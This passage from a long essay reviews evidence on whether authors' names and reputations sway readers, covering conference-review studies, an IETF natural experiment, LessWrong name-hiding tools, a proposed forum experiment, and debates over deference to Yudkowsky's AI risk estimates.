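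Paired papers can still differ in quality, which nobody can measure directly. So Elazar and colleagues looked for a second outcome that quality would affect but early posting would not, known as a *negative control*. If the early papers also do better on that outcome, posting cannot be the reason, and the size of the difference shows how much better they were to begin with. Their choice was whether a paper became highly cited within a fixed period after it first appeared in public. Starting the clock at first appearance matters, because otherwise the early papers would have had longer to collect citations. They then subtracted one difference from the other:

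effect of posting = (difference in acceptance rate) − (difference in share highly cited)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ICLR accepts 40% of the early papers and 30% of their partners, and that 32% of the early papers become highly cited, against 25% of the partners. The early papers have a 10-point advantage in acceptance, but 7 points of it, the size of their citation advantage, reflect better papers. The remaining 3 points are the effect of posting early.

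The real calculation gave a similar answer. Elazar and colleagues ran it nine ways, counting citations over one, two or three years and defining "highly cited" as the top half, quarter or tenth. The effect was below 4 points in seven of the nine and not statistically significant in four. The strictest versions, which they consider the most trustworthy, gave −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

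The method assumes that early posting does not affect citations. Over three years, the early papers received about 2.1 times as many citations as their partners, and Elazar and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. If some of it came from the publicity of posting first, the subtraction removes too much and the true effect on acceptance is larger. The method also assumes that better quality raises the chance of acceptance and the chance of many citations by the same number of points, which would be a coincidence. The citation difference also affects Sun's result. If early papers are cited so much more than similar late ones, the low citation counts of rejected papers posted after the decision are weaker evidence of reviewers' accuracy.

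Elazar and colleagues also found no significant difference between groups of authors, which seems to contradict Bharadhwaj. Differences in method explain much of the apparent contradiction. Bharadhwaj did not control for quality. If famous authors post their best work, that alone would produce a gap, which Elazar and colleagues' use of pairing and citations would remove. The studies also cover different years, and Bharadhwaj counted papers posted during review.

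But Elazar only failed to find a difference, using fewer than 1,500 pairs split into three groups, and the estimates vary widely. Before the citation adjustment, early posting was associated with a gain of 2 points for the top ten institutions and 12 points for everyone else, the reverse of the feared advantage for prestigious institutions. After one version of the adjustment, early posting was associated with a loss of 4.6 points for authors with under 500 citations and a gain of about 2 for better-known authors, which is the direction Bharadhwaj reported. The intervals are wide enough to include both patterns, so the data cannot rule out a modest advantage for famous authors.

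Zhao and colleagues, who also tested language models as reviewers, studied far more papers. They classed an ICLR 2026 submission as "de facto open" if a preprint appeared before reviewing began, and "de facto blind" if none appeared before the decisions. Among papers with a final decision, 5,189 were de facto open and 6,700 were de facto blind. They sorted institutions into ten tiers, using a university ranking and, for companies, a language model's judgment.

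Ratings rose with institutional prestige for papers with and without preprints, but more steeply for those with them. With prestige averaged across each paper's authors, each step up the tiers added 0.071 points for papers with a preprint and 0.050 for those without (p = 0.008 for the difference). The gap between the bottom and top tiers was therefore about 0.64 points with a preprint and 0.45 without. Most of the advantage was present even when reviewers had no preprint to find, and it probably reflects better papers or better writing. Visible names could explain at most the remaining 0.19 points on this measure. The difference between the two groups was smaller but still significant when prestige was based on the author at the most prestigious institution, and it was not significant when based on the first author.

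The difference was largest at ratings where it could affect the outcome. For papers with a preprint, one more tier raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but of at least 7 by only 0.3. The earlier objection applies here too, since authors chose whether to post. The OpenReview breach is less worrying than it might seem, because ICLR reset the scores.

### Area chairs and borderline papers

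Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined how area chairs decided borderline papers at ICLR from 2019 to 2025. They estimated the score that gave a paper an even chance of acceptance each year and kept the 10,416 papers closest to those scores. Papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than papers with the same scores and at least one such author. The affiliation data start in 2021, so this result excludes 2019 and 2020.

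The gap was 3.4 points for papers with a preprint posted before the decision and 0.2 points for papers without one. Ibrahim and colleagues had not committed to testing this difference in advance, but it is hard to explain unless someone learned the authors' names. It also bears on the open question of whether ICLR's area chairs can see names on the website. If they could, and used them, the gap should have appeared for papers without a preprint as well.

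The gap could mean that area chairs hold outsiders to a higher standard, or that they notice strengths that the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of Becker's test to distinguish these explanations. If outsiders face a higher standard, their accepted papers should be unusually good and do better afterwards. Their rejected papers should also do better than other rejected papers, since a fair standard would have let some of them in. The team could test the second prediction because ICLR makes its rejections public, and they found later published records for about 72% of the borderline ones.

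The comparison covered citations, two measures of novelty, a measure of how far a paper displaced earlier work, and the standing of the venue where a rejected paper eventually appeared. The 27 tests, which covered country and gender as well as prestige, gave no reliable evidence of a higher bar for acceptance.

This does not rule out discrimination by the area chairs. The test may miss statistical discrimination when the area chairs' estimates about groups of authors are accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues think that explanation fits their results. Such discrimination may even improve the conference program slightly, but double-blind review exists to prevent it, and an unknown author has no say in whether the average for unknown authors describes their paper.

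The team found the gap again in a preregistered analysis of ICLR 2026. That was an odd year for a replication, because after the OpenReview breach, preprints were no longer the main way to learn who had written a paper.

An earlier analysis of the same stage found the opposite. In *Causal inference with textual data*, the journal version of their work on ICLR from 2017 to 2022, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) matched 1,585 pairs of borderline papers. One paper in each pair was in the top 30% by its authors' average institution rank. The other came from the rest and had nearly identical scores, the same topic mix and a similar tone in its reviews. ICLR accepted 51.2% of the high-ranked papers and 53.7% of their partners. In pairs with average scores below 6, the figures were 15% and 21%, a statistically significant difference.

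Chen and colleagues caution that the lower-ranked papers may have been better in ways that scores do not record. Reviewers might also have inflated the scores of papers whose authors they recognized, in which case a fair area chair would seem biased against prestige. Leaving out pairs with a preprinted paper hardly changed the result, which counts against the second explanation.

The two teams defined prestige differently. Chen averaged over all the authors, while Ibrahim asked whether any author came from a leading institution, so a paper by one professor at a famous university and four students elsewhere could count as prestigious under Ibrahim's measure but not Chen's. The choice of measure easily reversed the findings for systems conferences, so the direction of either effect is uncertain. Both teams found small overall effects, of one to three decisions per hundred borderline papers.

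None of the ICLR studies reports results for safety papers separately. Elazar and colleagues sorted submissions into 20 topics, and the closest to safety were adversarial examples and interpretability. ICLR's records are public, so anyone could repeat the analysis on safety papers alone, but there would be too few of them to reliably detect a bias unless it was much larger than 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of 3.4 points takes roughly 3,400 borderline papers in each group, and in 2025 ICLR had 3,613 borderline papers on all subjects together.

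### Showing the names after the first review

The 2023 ITCS conference showed reviewers the authors' names only after they had judged a paper. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* analyzes what the reviewers did after seeing the names.

Members of the program committee could see other people's reviews once they had submitted their own, which might change their minds for reasons unrelated to names. The analysis therefore keeps a committee member's review only if it was the first for that paper. It keeps all the reviews by outside experts, who never saw anyone else's. That leaves 451 reviews.

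Reviewers changed the overall score in 32 of the 451 reviews (7.1%), more often down than up. The changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions (0.02, p = 0.72). Reviewers had stated beforehand whether they knew who the authors were, and 110 of the reviews came from people who did. They changed 5.5% of their scores, against 7.5% for those who did not know, so most of the changes probably had nothing to do with the names.

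Reviewers changed their rating of their own expertise in 17 reviews, usually raising it. They were more likely to raise it after learning that a paper they liked came from a highly ranked institution, or that one they disliked came from a lower-ranked one. The correlation was weak (0.12, p = 0.03) and comes from very few reviews, but it looks like double counting, with reviewers taking the author's standing as confirmation of a judgment they had already made.

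Huber's reviewers, who saw the name before they judged the paper, differed by tens of percentage points. Scores changed much less at ITCS, perhaps because a reader who has worked through a proof learns little more from a name. Reviewers may also dislike retracting a score, particularly when the organizers have told them that someone will study their changes. The conference kept no accessible record of edits to review text or of committee discussions, where names could still have mattered.

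Of the 200 people who answered a survey afterwards, a large majority wanted to hide names for at least part of the process. Some still found names useful, arguing that a track record helps when a proof is too long to check fully or the reviewer is unfamiliar with the area, and that some authors have a history of errors. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* also records a suggestion to use names only for judging correctness. Reviewers would give one score for the quality of the result and another for their confidence that it is correct, and could change only the confidence score after seeing the names.

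## A natural experiment on names and attention among internet engineers

Conference records reveal little about work that nobody opens. Studying how names affect what people read requires a community whose members choose what to read, and an accident that removes names for reasons unrelated to the work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write technical standards for the internet, had both for about four years. In *Status, Quality, and Attention*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) used the accident to look for the effect Lord Rayleigh experienced in thousands of proposals.

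Anyone can take part in the IETF, which has no formal membership, according to the IETF's *Analysing Internet Standards* (2026). An author posts a proposal, called an Internet Draft, on a public server, and other engineers discuss it on email lists and at three meetings a year. Authors can revise a draft as often as they like, but it expires after six months without a revision. Official rejections are rare. Successful drafts become permanent documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). During the study the IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages, so reading everything would have meant more than 1,800 pages a week.

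### Why some names went missing

An email to a general list announces each draft, with its title, authors and abstract. Clerical staff used to type these announcements. From 1999, when submissions were rising fast, they sometimes named only the first author or two and replaced the rest with "et al." The staff said they tried to include every name but gave up when they were busy, usually just before a meeting. This fits the archive, where the use of "et al." peaks before each meeting.

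This is a natural experiment because events outside the researchers' control hid some names and not others, for reasons unrelated to the authors' ability or fame. The first page of every draft listed all its authors, so "et al." hid a name only from people who had not opened the draft.

Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a team that develops standards in one area. A chair's job is roughly like a journal editor's, since the chair manages the group's documents and decides when its members have reached consensus. About a quarter of the drafts that individuals submitted on their own initiative had a chair among the authors.

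Comparing chairs' drafts with and without "et al." would exaggerate the effect of the name. Drafts that arrive in the rush before a meeting compete with many others and may be less polished, so they would do worse even with every name showing. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore used a difference-in-differences analysis, with ordinary authors' drafts, which suffer from the same rush, as the comparison:

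effect of the name = (loss when "et al." hides a chair) − (loss when "et al." hides only ordinary authors)

The publication rates below follow from the simplest model in the 2009 working paper, which covers 3,719 individual submissions from 2000 to 2003.

| | All names listed | "Et al." hides names | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair among the authors | 15.6% | 3.9% | 11.7 points |
| No chair | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 points |
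| Gap | 10.1 points | 3.5 points | 6.6 points |

Chairs had a 10.1-point advantage when the announcement showed their names, and 6.6 points of it depended on the name. The working paper therefore claims that names explain up to two-thirds of the benefit of having a high-status author. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, gives the figure as up to three-quarters.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. "Et al." hid a chair's name on only 127 of these drafts, so 6.6 points amounts to about eight publications. In a 2008 version, Simcoe, Waguespack and Lee Fleming first compared drafts with two or three authors on which a chair was not the first author. The IETF published 13% of them when the announcement showed the chair's name and 4% of the 54 drafts where it did not. It published 5% to 6% of ordinary authors' drafts either way. But when the team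 added ordinary authors' drafts to the model, the share of the chairs' advantage attributed to the name fell to about half. When they also included longer author lists, it fell to a third and was no longer statistically significant.

Staff usually kept the first author's name, so the hidden chairs were mostly second or later authors, who may have contributed less. Simcoe and Waguespack got similar estimates when they left out every draft with a chair as first author. They describe a sample without single-author drafts, but an appendix counts 1,554 of them among the 3,719 drafts. Staff could not replace a lone author's name with "et al.", so these drafts all fall in the "names listed" column. After adjusting for the number of authors, Simcoe and Waguespack still attribute most of the advantage to names.

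Readers may have been responding to an author's publication record rather than their position as chair. When the model included both, the effect of hiding a chair's name shrank to almost nothing, but hiding the name of an author who had published many RFCs still put a draft at a disadvantage. Chairs tend to have published a lot, though, so the data can't fully separate the two.

### Attention before judgment

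Hiding a chair's name also reduced discussion. Drafts with no chair among the authors came up on an average of 1.2 email lists. A visible chair added 0.7 lists, and hiding the name reduced that gain by 0.5. Drafts with a visible chair went through about 0.7 more rounds of revision, and hiding the name removed nearly all of that gain. These drafts also drew 2.3 more replies, and hiding the name reduced that gain by 1.1, but a reduction that size could be chance. When the team measured status by past publications instead, the loss of replies was statistically significant and the loss of revisions was not.

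A draft that nobody discusses can fail without anyone judging it bad. Its authors may take the silence as a rejection and let it expire, or they may miss the comments that would have improved it. Simcoe and Waguespack think a little early attention can help a draft a lot, which would explain how one or two extra messages could be associated with such a difference in publication. They did not test that link directly.

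The first page of each draft listed every author, which is stronger evidence that names worked mainly through attention. The reviewers and editors who decided on publication could see all the names, as could anyone else who opened the draft. "Et al." could therefore mostly affect only whether an engineer with a full inbox opened the draft. Some people may have commented after reading only the abstract, in which case the name could have influenced their judgment too.

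The same fact limits what the study can show about the credence effect. Chairs may have kept a 3.5-point advantage under "et al." because they wrote better drafts, or because readers could see their names and favored their drafts.

Simcoe and Waguespack also looked at 1,326 working-group drafts. Groups often commission these, and the IETF published 47% of them, compared with 7% of individual submissions. Hiding a chair's name made no measurable difference here, which they attribute to the extra scrutiny these drafts get from the start. That explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 54 of the drafts had a hidden chair, and the 95% interval extends to roughly 16 points in either direction, so it easily includes the 6.6-point effect found for individual submissions.

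A study of biologists gives firmer support to the idea that a name matters less once others have vouched for the work. As MIT News reports in *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang took 3,636 papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. They paired each with a paper from the same journal that had the same early citations. After the appointments, the winners' papers gained 12% more citations than expected. The gain was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, and the appointment added little to papers in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*.

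Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, found a similar contrast between preprints and journals. Citations were more unequal among preprints than among papers in comparable journals in every field they examined, and authors who were prominent in journals had an even larger advantage in preprints. This is only a correlation, and citations to preprints were about as unequal whether or not a journal later published them, which does not fit the idea that screening makes citations more equal.

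### Becker's outcomes test

Engineers who favored chairs' drafts might have been predicting quality from the name (statistical discrimination) or holding chairs to a lower standard (taste-based discrimination). Simcoe and Waguespack used Becker's outcomes test to find out which. Ibrahim and colleagues later applied a version of the test to borderline ICLR papers.

Suppose the IETF publishes chairs' drafts above a quality level c₁ and everyone else's above c₂. If chairs get a free pass, c₁ is lower than c₂, and some weak drafts by chairs are published. As long as both groups write drafts of the same range of quality, the chairs' published work should then be worse on average:

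average quality of chairs' drafts above c₁ < average quality of others' drafts above c₂

Simcoe and Waguespack used citations to measure the quality of 479 RFCs that began as individual submissions between 1995 and 2003. People inside the IETF might cite a chair out of respect, so the team also counted citations from US patents and academic journals, whose authors have less reason to flatter anyone at the IETF. The multipliers below compare citations to RFCs that have a chair as an author with citations to those that don't, so holding chairs to a lower standard should push the multipliers below 1.

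| Citations from | Average per RFC | Chair multiplier | Multiplier with controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other RFCs | 10.9 | 7.4 | 1.9 (not significant) |
| US patents | 1.3 | 1.2 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Academic journals | 0.8 | 0.8 (not significant) | 0.5 |

Chairs' work got far more citations inside the community, but there was no clear difference outside it. The controls include the authors' past publications, which were associated with more citations from both other RFCs and journals. The association with journal citations partly offsets the low multiplier for chairs in the last row.

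Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that names were a useful filter, because they found no clear evidence that chairs' published work was worse. But insiders may simply favor one another. Simcoe and Waguespack partly accept this, since reconciling the first row with the second requires some favoritism in how IETF authors cite one another. If engineers favor chairs when choosing what to cite, they probably also favor them somewhat when choosing what to read and support. The first row could also have a more innocent explanation, such as chairs working on the protocols that other IETF authors most need to build on. The sevenfold gap is also fragile, because the 2008 version of the paper found differences of less than 10% for all three kinds of citation.

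Finding no difference outside the IETF is weak evidence that the filter was fair. Patents and journals rarely cited these documents, so the patent result is compatible with chairs' work getting anywhere from a third fewer citations than other people's to more than twice as many.

The test also compares averages, although a free pass affects only the weakest published drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary authors' RFCs each earn 10 citations, and that chairs publish ten RFCs, of which eight earn 5 citations and two earn 30. Both groups average 10, so the test finds no difference, even though eight of the chairs' ten RFCs would have failed the standard applied to everyone else. The comparison also excludes drafts that were never published, so it misses good ones that expired because nobody knew the author.

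### How closely the IETF resembles an alignment forum

Like forum readers, IETF participants chose what to read from far more than they could manage, most of it of uncertain quality. They commented in public under their own names. As on many forums, a small core wrote much of the discussion. Khare, Karan and colleagues found in *The Web We Weave* that between 2000 and 2019 the most influential tenth of participants sent about 44% of the emails, and that authors' positions in the email network helped predict whether working groups would adopt their drafts. Barnes, Karan and colleagues (2023) found in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* that people in senior roles received a higher proportion of incoming messages than regular participants, although receiving messages is part of a chair's job.

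Unlike a forum, the IETF also formally decides what to publish. A standard is useless unless other companies adopt it, so an engineer might follow a chair's draft because the chair has the influence to get it approved. Simcoe and Waguespack acknowledge that a name can signal political influence as well as quality. Readers of alignment posts have less need to guess which side will win.

The other big difference is that forums show posts with higher votes to more people, whereas every IETF draft got its own announcement, whoever wrote it. If an author's name attracts the first few votes, those votes bring in more readers, so names could have a larger effect on a forum than they did at the IETF.

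*Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) tested how usernames affect votes on comments on a news site similar to Reddit. For 89 weeks the site randomly hid commenters' usernames from some viewers, so the same comment was seen both with and without a name. The experiment covered nearly 350,000 comments and more than 6,400 viewers. Seeing names made people vote faster and follow the commenter's reputation more closely in their votes.

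Well-regarded commenters got more up-votes even when viewers could not see who they were, presumably because they wrote better comments. Showing the name widened their lead. In *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) report that reputation had an effect of 0.424 on up-votes without names and that showing names added 0.163, so names account for 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.424), or 28%, of the total effect. For down-votes the share is 61%. When Chand and colleagues reran the analysis, they got 26% and 60%. The models behind these figures explain only about 4% to 7% of the variation in how people voted, so a press release from MIT Sloan (2022) is wrong to present the 61% as more than half of all that variation.

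These results complicate the idea that names mainly affect attention. In *New Working Paper*, Taylor (2014) summarized an earlier analysis of the experiment, which reported that names changed both who voted and what voters thought of the comment. A short comment takes seconds to read, so using the name to decide whether to read it saves little time, and an up-vote may express approval of the person as much as belief in what they wrote. In simulations of a different ranking system, Taylor and colleagues also found that a site could improve the quality of its content by counting votes from viewers who had not seen the author's name.

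## Reading with names hidden on LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong readers have been able to hide authors' names for most of the site's history. Soon after the first tool for this appeared, some readers proposed giving more weight to votes cast without seeing names. Taylor and colleagues later simulated a similar idea.

### The anti-kibitzer

In 2009, the year LessWrong opened, Marcello Herreshoff wrote the first anti-kibitzer, a small Firefox script that hid names and scores on every LessWrong page and had a button to show them again. A kibitzer is an onlooker who offers opinions on someone else's card game. In *LessWrong antikibitzer*, Herreshoff explained that earlier votes seemed to sway later ones, and that some users thought high-status commenters got too many up-votes.

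The first version did not hide names in the list of recent comments at the side of the page, so people could still learn who had written a comment before they reached it. A volunteer then built the tool into the site, probably in 2010, as an option in each user's preferences. This version also hid names in the sidebars and the reader's own score.

The option disappeared when the LessWrong team rebuilt the site in about 2018. GreaterWrong, a separate website that shows the same posts in a different design, added its own button. The button replaces each name on a page with an arbitrary letter, so a reader can follow an argument between A and B without knowing who they are. GreaterWrong also has a copy of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, with the same button.

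Herreshoff updated his script for the rebuilt site in about 2020. *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* describes how it covers each username with a bar whose color and length represent that user. Users soon found that the home page showed names for about three seconds before the script took effect, and that the order of the comments revealed which had the most votes.

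The 2009 script and the 2010 preference no longer work. Herreshoff confirmed the newer script only as of May 2020, and any change to LessWrong's layout can break such tools. The GreaterWrong button is the most complete option. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, a post by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, describes a LessWrong account setting that hides usernames until the reader hovers over them. Turner removes scores separately, with browser filters that also cover the Alignment Forum.

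### What users noticed

Within about a day of writing the script, Herreshoff had mistaken several other people's comments for Yudkowsky's. He thought this might have happened because people were copying Yudkowsky's style. Forum readers, like conference reviewers, still guess who wrote something when they can't see a name. In the same period, Herreshoff also found good arguments in comments by people he had been "too quick to dismiss as trolls".

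One user commented under Herreshoff's post that, after two days, they were deciding whom to read carefully by skimming what people had written, instead of by status, as before. Another expected to use the script often because they found the "social game" around karma tiring. A third caught themselves about to reply to one of their own old comments.

One user hesitated to hide names because one author made good points but tended to skip over complications. The gaps were important and hard to spot, and seeing the author's name reminded the user to look for them. The name made this user more critical, whereas people usually fear that names make readers less critical.

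A commenter on Turner's post hid usernames when they first joined LessWrong, but their motivation to read anything "dropped off a bunch", and they changed the setting back about a week later. They thought this was probably a bad sign about why they read the site. In another discussion, a user who had hidden names and scores since joining said that when they checked, they usually agreed with the crowd's verdict.

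These are all anecdotes from volunteers, most of whom already suspected themselves of bias, and nobody tested whether their judgments improved. One commenter asked Herreshoff for a version that would log their votes with names showing and with names hidden, so they could learn about their own biases. Nobody on the thread reported making one.

### Whether to hide names by default

In *The Forum should consider anonymizing names*, Guthmann (June 2022) suggested several ways the EA Forum could hide names, including an optional add-on, showing names only when a reader clicks, hiding names only on posts that present arguments, and a one-week trial. He wanted votes and attention to follow the quality of arguments, but admitted he had no concrete evidence that names interfered with this. Joseph Lemien commented that he remembered decent but unremarkable posts by influential people getting far more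 upvotes within hours than similar posts by unknown authors, though he could not name an example.

Those first hours matter on a site that ranks by votes. Turner cites a 2013 experiment by Lev Muchnik and colleagues on a news site, in which a single up-vote at the start made later readers 32% more likely to vote positively and raised final scores by 25% on average. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in reply to Turner that a post whose score falls to −5 disappears by default even from the page that lists all posts. A familiar name may protect a post from early down-votes.

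Hiding names might help newcomers less than this suggests, because readers would still see grammatical errors and writing style. In *Do Anglo EAs care less about the opinions of Non-Anglo EAs* (2023), the user titotal argued that the EA Forum's bigger problem was its harshness toward minor grammatical errors and toward anyone who didn't write in its dispassionate, jargon-heavy style.

There is also an argument for independent judgment that doesn't depend on newcomers. One of Turner's commenters pointed out that it is rational to believe authors with an accurate track record. Another agreed but replied that people who cast karma votes based on such signals only pass on what others already thought. Goldman makes the same point about experts who follow one another.

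*Modesty and diversity*, a post from the early days of the rebuilt site, proposes that readers read, vote and comment with names and scores hidden, then reveal them and use them to settle on an overall view. The vote records the reader's own judgment of the argument, while their final belief can still take account of who wrote it. The ITCS conference showed names to its reviewers in a similar order. The procedure also gives readers a reason to work through an argument that they may end up setting aside because the experts disagree.

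Habryka's main objection to Turner is that the proposal does not help anyone choose what to read. He reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past, and he called the username "maybe the most important quality signal". It also shows him how a comment fits into a conversation, for instance that the post's author is replying. Turner had suggested moving names and scores below the text, where readers could glance at them first if they wanted to. Habryka replied that this works in the site's feed, which cuts comments short, but not for long posts. By the end of the exchange, Turner was leaning toward keeping karma at the top.

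A commenter on the original anti-kibitzer post raised a different objection. People sometimes take a contrary opinion seriously only because someone they respect holds it, and the commenter thought this probably helped them develop more than discovering a good argument by a stranger. If that is right, hiding names would make some readers more closed-minded. The claim would be easier to believe with examples, but the commenter gave none.

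Guy Raveh objected to Guthmann on grounds of accountability, writing that "it's easy to write fringy or even harmful things when you're anonymous". In December 2025 another user replied with figures from the comment service Disqus, according to which people using pseudonyms wrote better comments than people using their real names. Raveh answered that the figures did not measure the harms he meant. *Consider changing your forum username to your real name* quotes the EA Forum's own guide, which encourages real names for the sake of "community bonding" but does not require them.

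Raveh's worry is a good reason not to let everyone publish anonymously, but it barely applies to hiding names on the reader's screen, where one click reveals the author. Raveh did not mind an optional tool of that kind. Guthmann also said he opposed full anonymity. Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, thought that even hiding names on screen would fail on much of the EA Forum, because organizations use it for fundraising, job advertisements and annual reports, and an annual report makes clear which organization wrote it. Alignment posts are easier to separate from their authors, although a post that continues a series or describes a laboratory's own model also reveals its source.

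### Publishing every post anonymously for a few weeks

The thread *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* proposes making all LessWrong posts anonymous for some number of weeks and allowing up-votes only during that time. The site could keep a second tally for later votes. If authors received about as many votes as they did under their names, that would be evidence that readers judge each post independently.

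One reply was that the comparison would have to control for views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-known author's post normally gets 1,000 views and 50 votes, and that an anonymous post by the same author gets 400 views and 20 votes. Votes fall by 60%, but one viewer in twenty votes in both cases, so the whole loss comes from fewer people opening the post. This would be an attention effect, but the vote totals alone would make it look as though readers had judged the anonymous post to be worse.

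Other replies defended using names, arguing that posts build on earlier ones and that status tracks quality. The proposal would also make everyone anonymous at once, so authors could hold back their best work until names returned, and a busy month or a major model release could change voting for reasons unrelated to names. Comparing readers who see names with readers who don't, during the same weeks, would avoid this. One user suggested using people who already have the anti-kibitzer turned on, but worried that there were so few of them that the figures might reveal how individuals had voted.

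Karma could also expose anonymous authors. In *How concerned are you about LW reputation management*, a LessWrong developer said he had long considered an official option to post anonymously and reveal the name later. The difficulty was that someone could vote on an anonymous comment and then check whose karma had changed, by hand for a few suspects or with a program for hundreds.

In *Do Anglo EAs care less about the opinions of Non-Anglo EAs*, Nick Laing suggested two studies that would not require changing the site. A team could rate posts without seeing the authors' names, then compare the karma of similarly rated posts by different people. Or the same person could write similar posts under randomly assigned pseudonyms, which Laing admitted would mean experimenting on users without their consent. Made-up names could show whether readers respond to apparent nationality or gender, but they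 could not test the effect of fame, because an invented author has no reputation.

### What the karma figures show so far

Nobody appears to have published either of Laing's studies. No published analysis of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum seems to compare anonymous with named posts, or to relate karma to authors' identities, while accounting for post quality. Taylor and colleagues' experiment on a news site is still the closest evidence.

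The pseudonymous writer gwern ran an experiment on LessWrong that tested the effect of early votes and comments rather than author names. According to Turner's summary, gwern followed posts by eight authors and used a second account to up-vote or down-vote each post at random, leaving a stock comment such as "downvoted, not enough math". A month later, the two groups differed by about 10 points of karma on average, after an adjustment for one very popular post by Scott Alexander. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

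*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compares the karma of the first ten posts to win the EA Forum Prize with one researcher's estimates of their value. It does not examine whether an author's reputation affects karma. A correlation between fame and karma across the whole forum would not by itself show such an effect, since well-known authors may write better posts.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

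LessWrong or the EA Forum could hide names at random, as the news site did, but at two points. Each time a post appeared in a reader's list, the software would randomly show or hide the author's name. If the name was hidden and the reader opened the post, the software would again randomly show or hide the name, this time above the text.

The second draw is needed because a name changes who opens a post. A famous author's fans will open it when they see the name, so comparing readers who saw the name in the list with those who did not would mix the name's effect on judgment with a difference between the readers. Drawing again after the click gives two groups who chose the post under the same conditions. Huber and colleagues separated invitations from manuscripts for the same reason. The site could then calculate, separately for well-known and little-known authors:

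attention effect = (share who open the post when the list shows the name) − (share who open it when the list hides the name)

credence effect = (average belief with the name on the page) − (average belief without it), among readers whose list hid the name

Votes alone would be a poor measure of belief, though LessWrong's separate agreement vote is closer. It would be better to ask a sample of readers, at the end of a post, how likely they think its main claim is to be true. The site should also record how long people spend on the page, since a name can affect how carefully they read, and how often they move the pointer over a hidden name. Asking some readers to guess the author would show how well the names were hidden.

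There are enough clicks to test the effect of showing an author's name. If readers open 10% of the posts they scroll past, about 15,000 listings with the name and 15,000 without would usually be enough to detect a rise to 11%. A thousand readers scrolling past 30 posts each would provide those 30,000 listings for one kind of author, although the site would need somewhat more because each reader's choices are related. Beliefs are harder to collect, and detecting a five-point difference would take about 400 answers in each group if the answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

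Habryka has little faith in such tests, writing that he had spent hundreds of hours on randomized tests of site features and "basically never learned anything useful from them". The news site that hid names at random had a huge number of short comments for readers to vote on, whereas a test confined to alignment posts might take a year or more. Unless the site also hid karma, the test would understate the name's total influence, because everyone would see scores that already include votes from people who saw the name.

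Suppose that showing names leads more people to open well-known authors' posts but doesn't change how much readers believe a post once they open it. That would be an attention effect without a credence effect. Little-known authors would be losing potential readers when people choose which posts to open, so the forum could help them more by showing their posts to more people than by hiding the names above the text.

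If visible names instead raised belief but not clicks, that would mean readers choose by title or topic and then give well-known authors extra credit. It would then make sense to hide the name until the reader has voted. If visible names raised both clicks and belief, the forum would have reason to try both remedies. If they raised neither, reputation might still have an effect through early votes or recommendations elsewhere, or readers might have recognized the authors anyway, which their guesses would show.

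None of these results would show whether readers were wrong to use the name. To test that, people who had not seen the names would have to assess the posts later, perhaps after a year. They would need to use replications and resolved forecasts where possible, because the *TASTE* raters often disagreed when they had only a text to judge. If the posts that people opened because of the name turned out better than the ones they would otherwise have read, the name was a useful filter. The credence effect was an improvement in judgment if readers who saw the name had beliefs closer to the later assessments than readers who did not, and the name misled them if their beliefs were further off.

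## Reports of deference and in-group trust in alignment research

The remaining evidence from inside alignment research comes from personal accounts. One account can show that something happened, or that an insider thinks it happens often, but not how common it is. Several of the people giving these accounts also have a stake in the argument.

Most of the accounts concern *deference*, which means moving one's belief towards a person's view because that person holds it, apart from any arguments they give. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguishes deferring to people because they probably know better from going along with them because it is formally or socially expected. Outsiders often can't tell which is happening. For example, a junior researcher who repeats a supervisor's forecast may trust it, or may want to keep their job.

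### Yudkowsky's risk estimates

In April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay, "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction from misaligned AI as almost certain. In June, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI responded on the EA Forum with "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk more than anyone else, but argued that people should not defer to his estimates more than to those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He noted that Yudkowsky had not asked anyone to defer to him and had often warned against it.

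Garfinkel relied mainly on old predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI beyond the human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a scenario in which a few programmers with little computing power build an AI that rewrites its own code and soon takes over the world. Garfinkel counts the first two as clear failures and the third as badly overconfident, since AI progress has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. He says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, so the list is good evidence that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong but doesn't show how often.

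Garfinkel made his most direct claim about the influence of an author's reputation in reflections he posted after the discussion. He wrote that Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" contained few arguments but had a big effect on the community, and that he could not imagine a similar essay by someone else having nearly as much effect. He concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs themselves influence people, in addition to his reasons for them.

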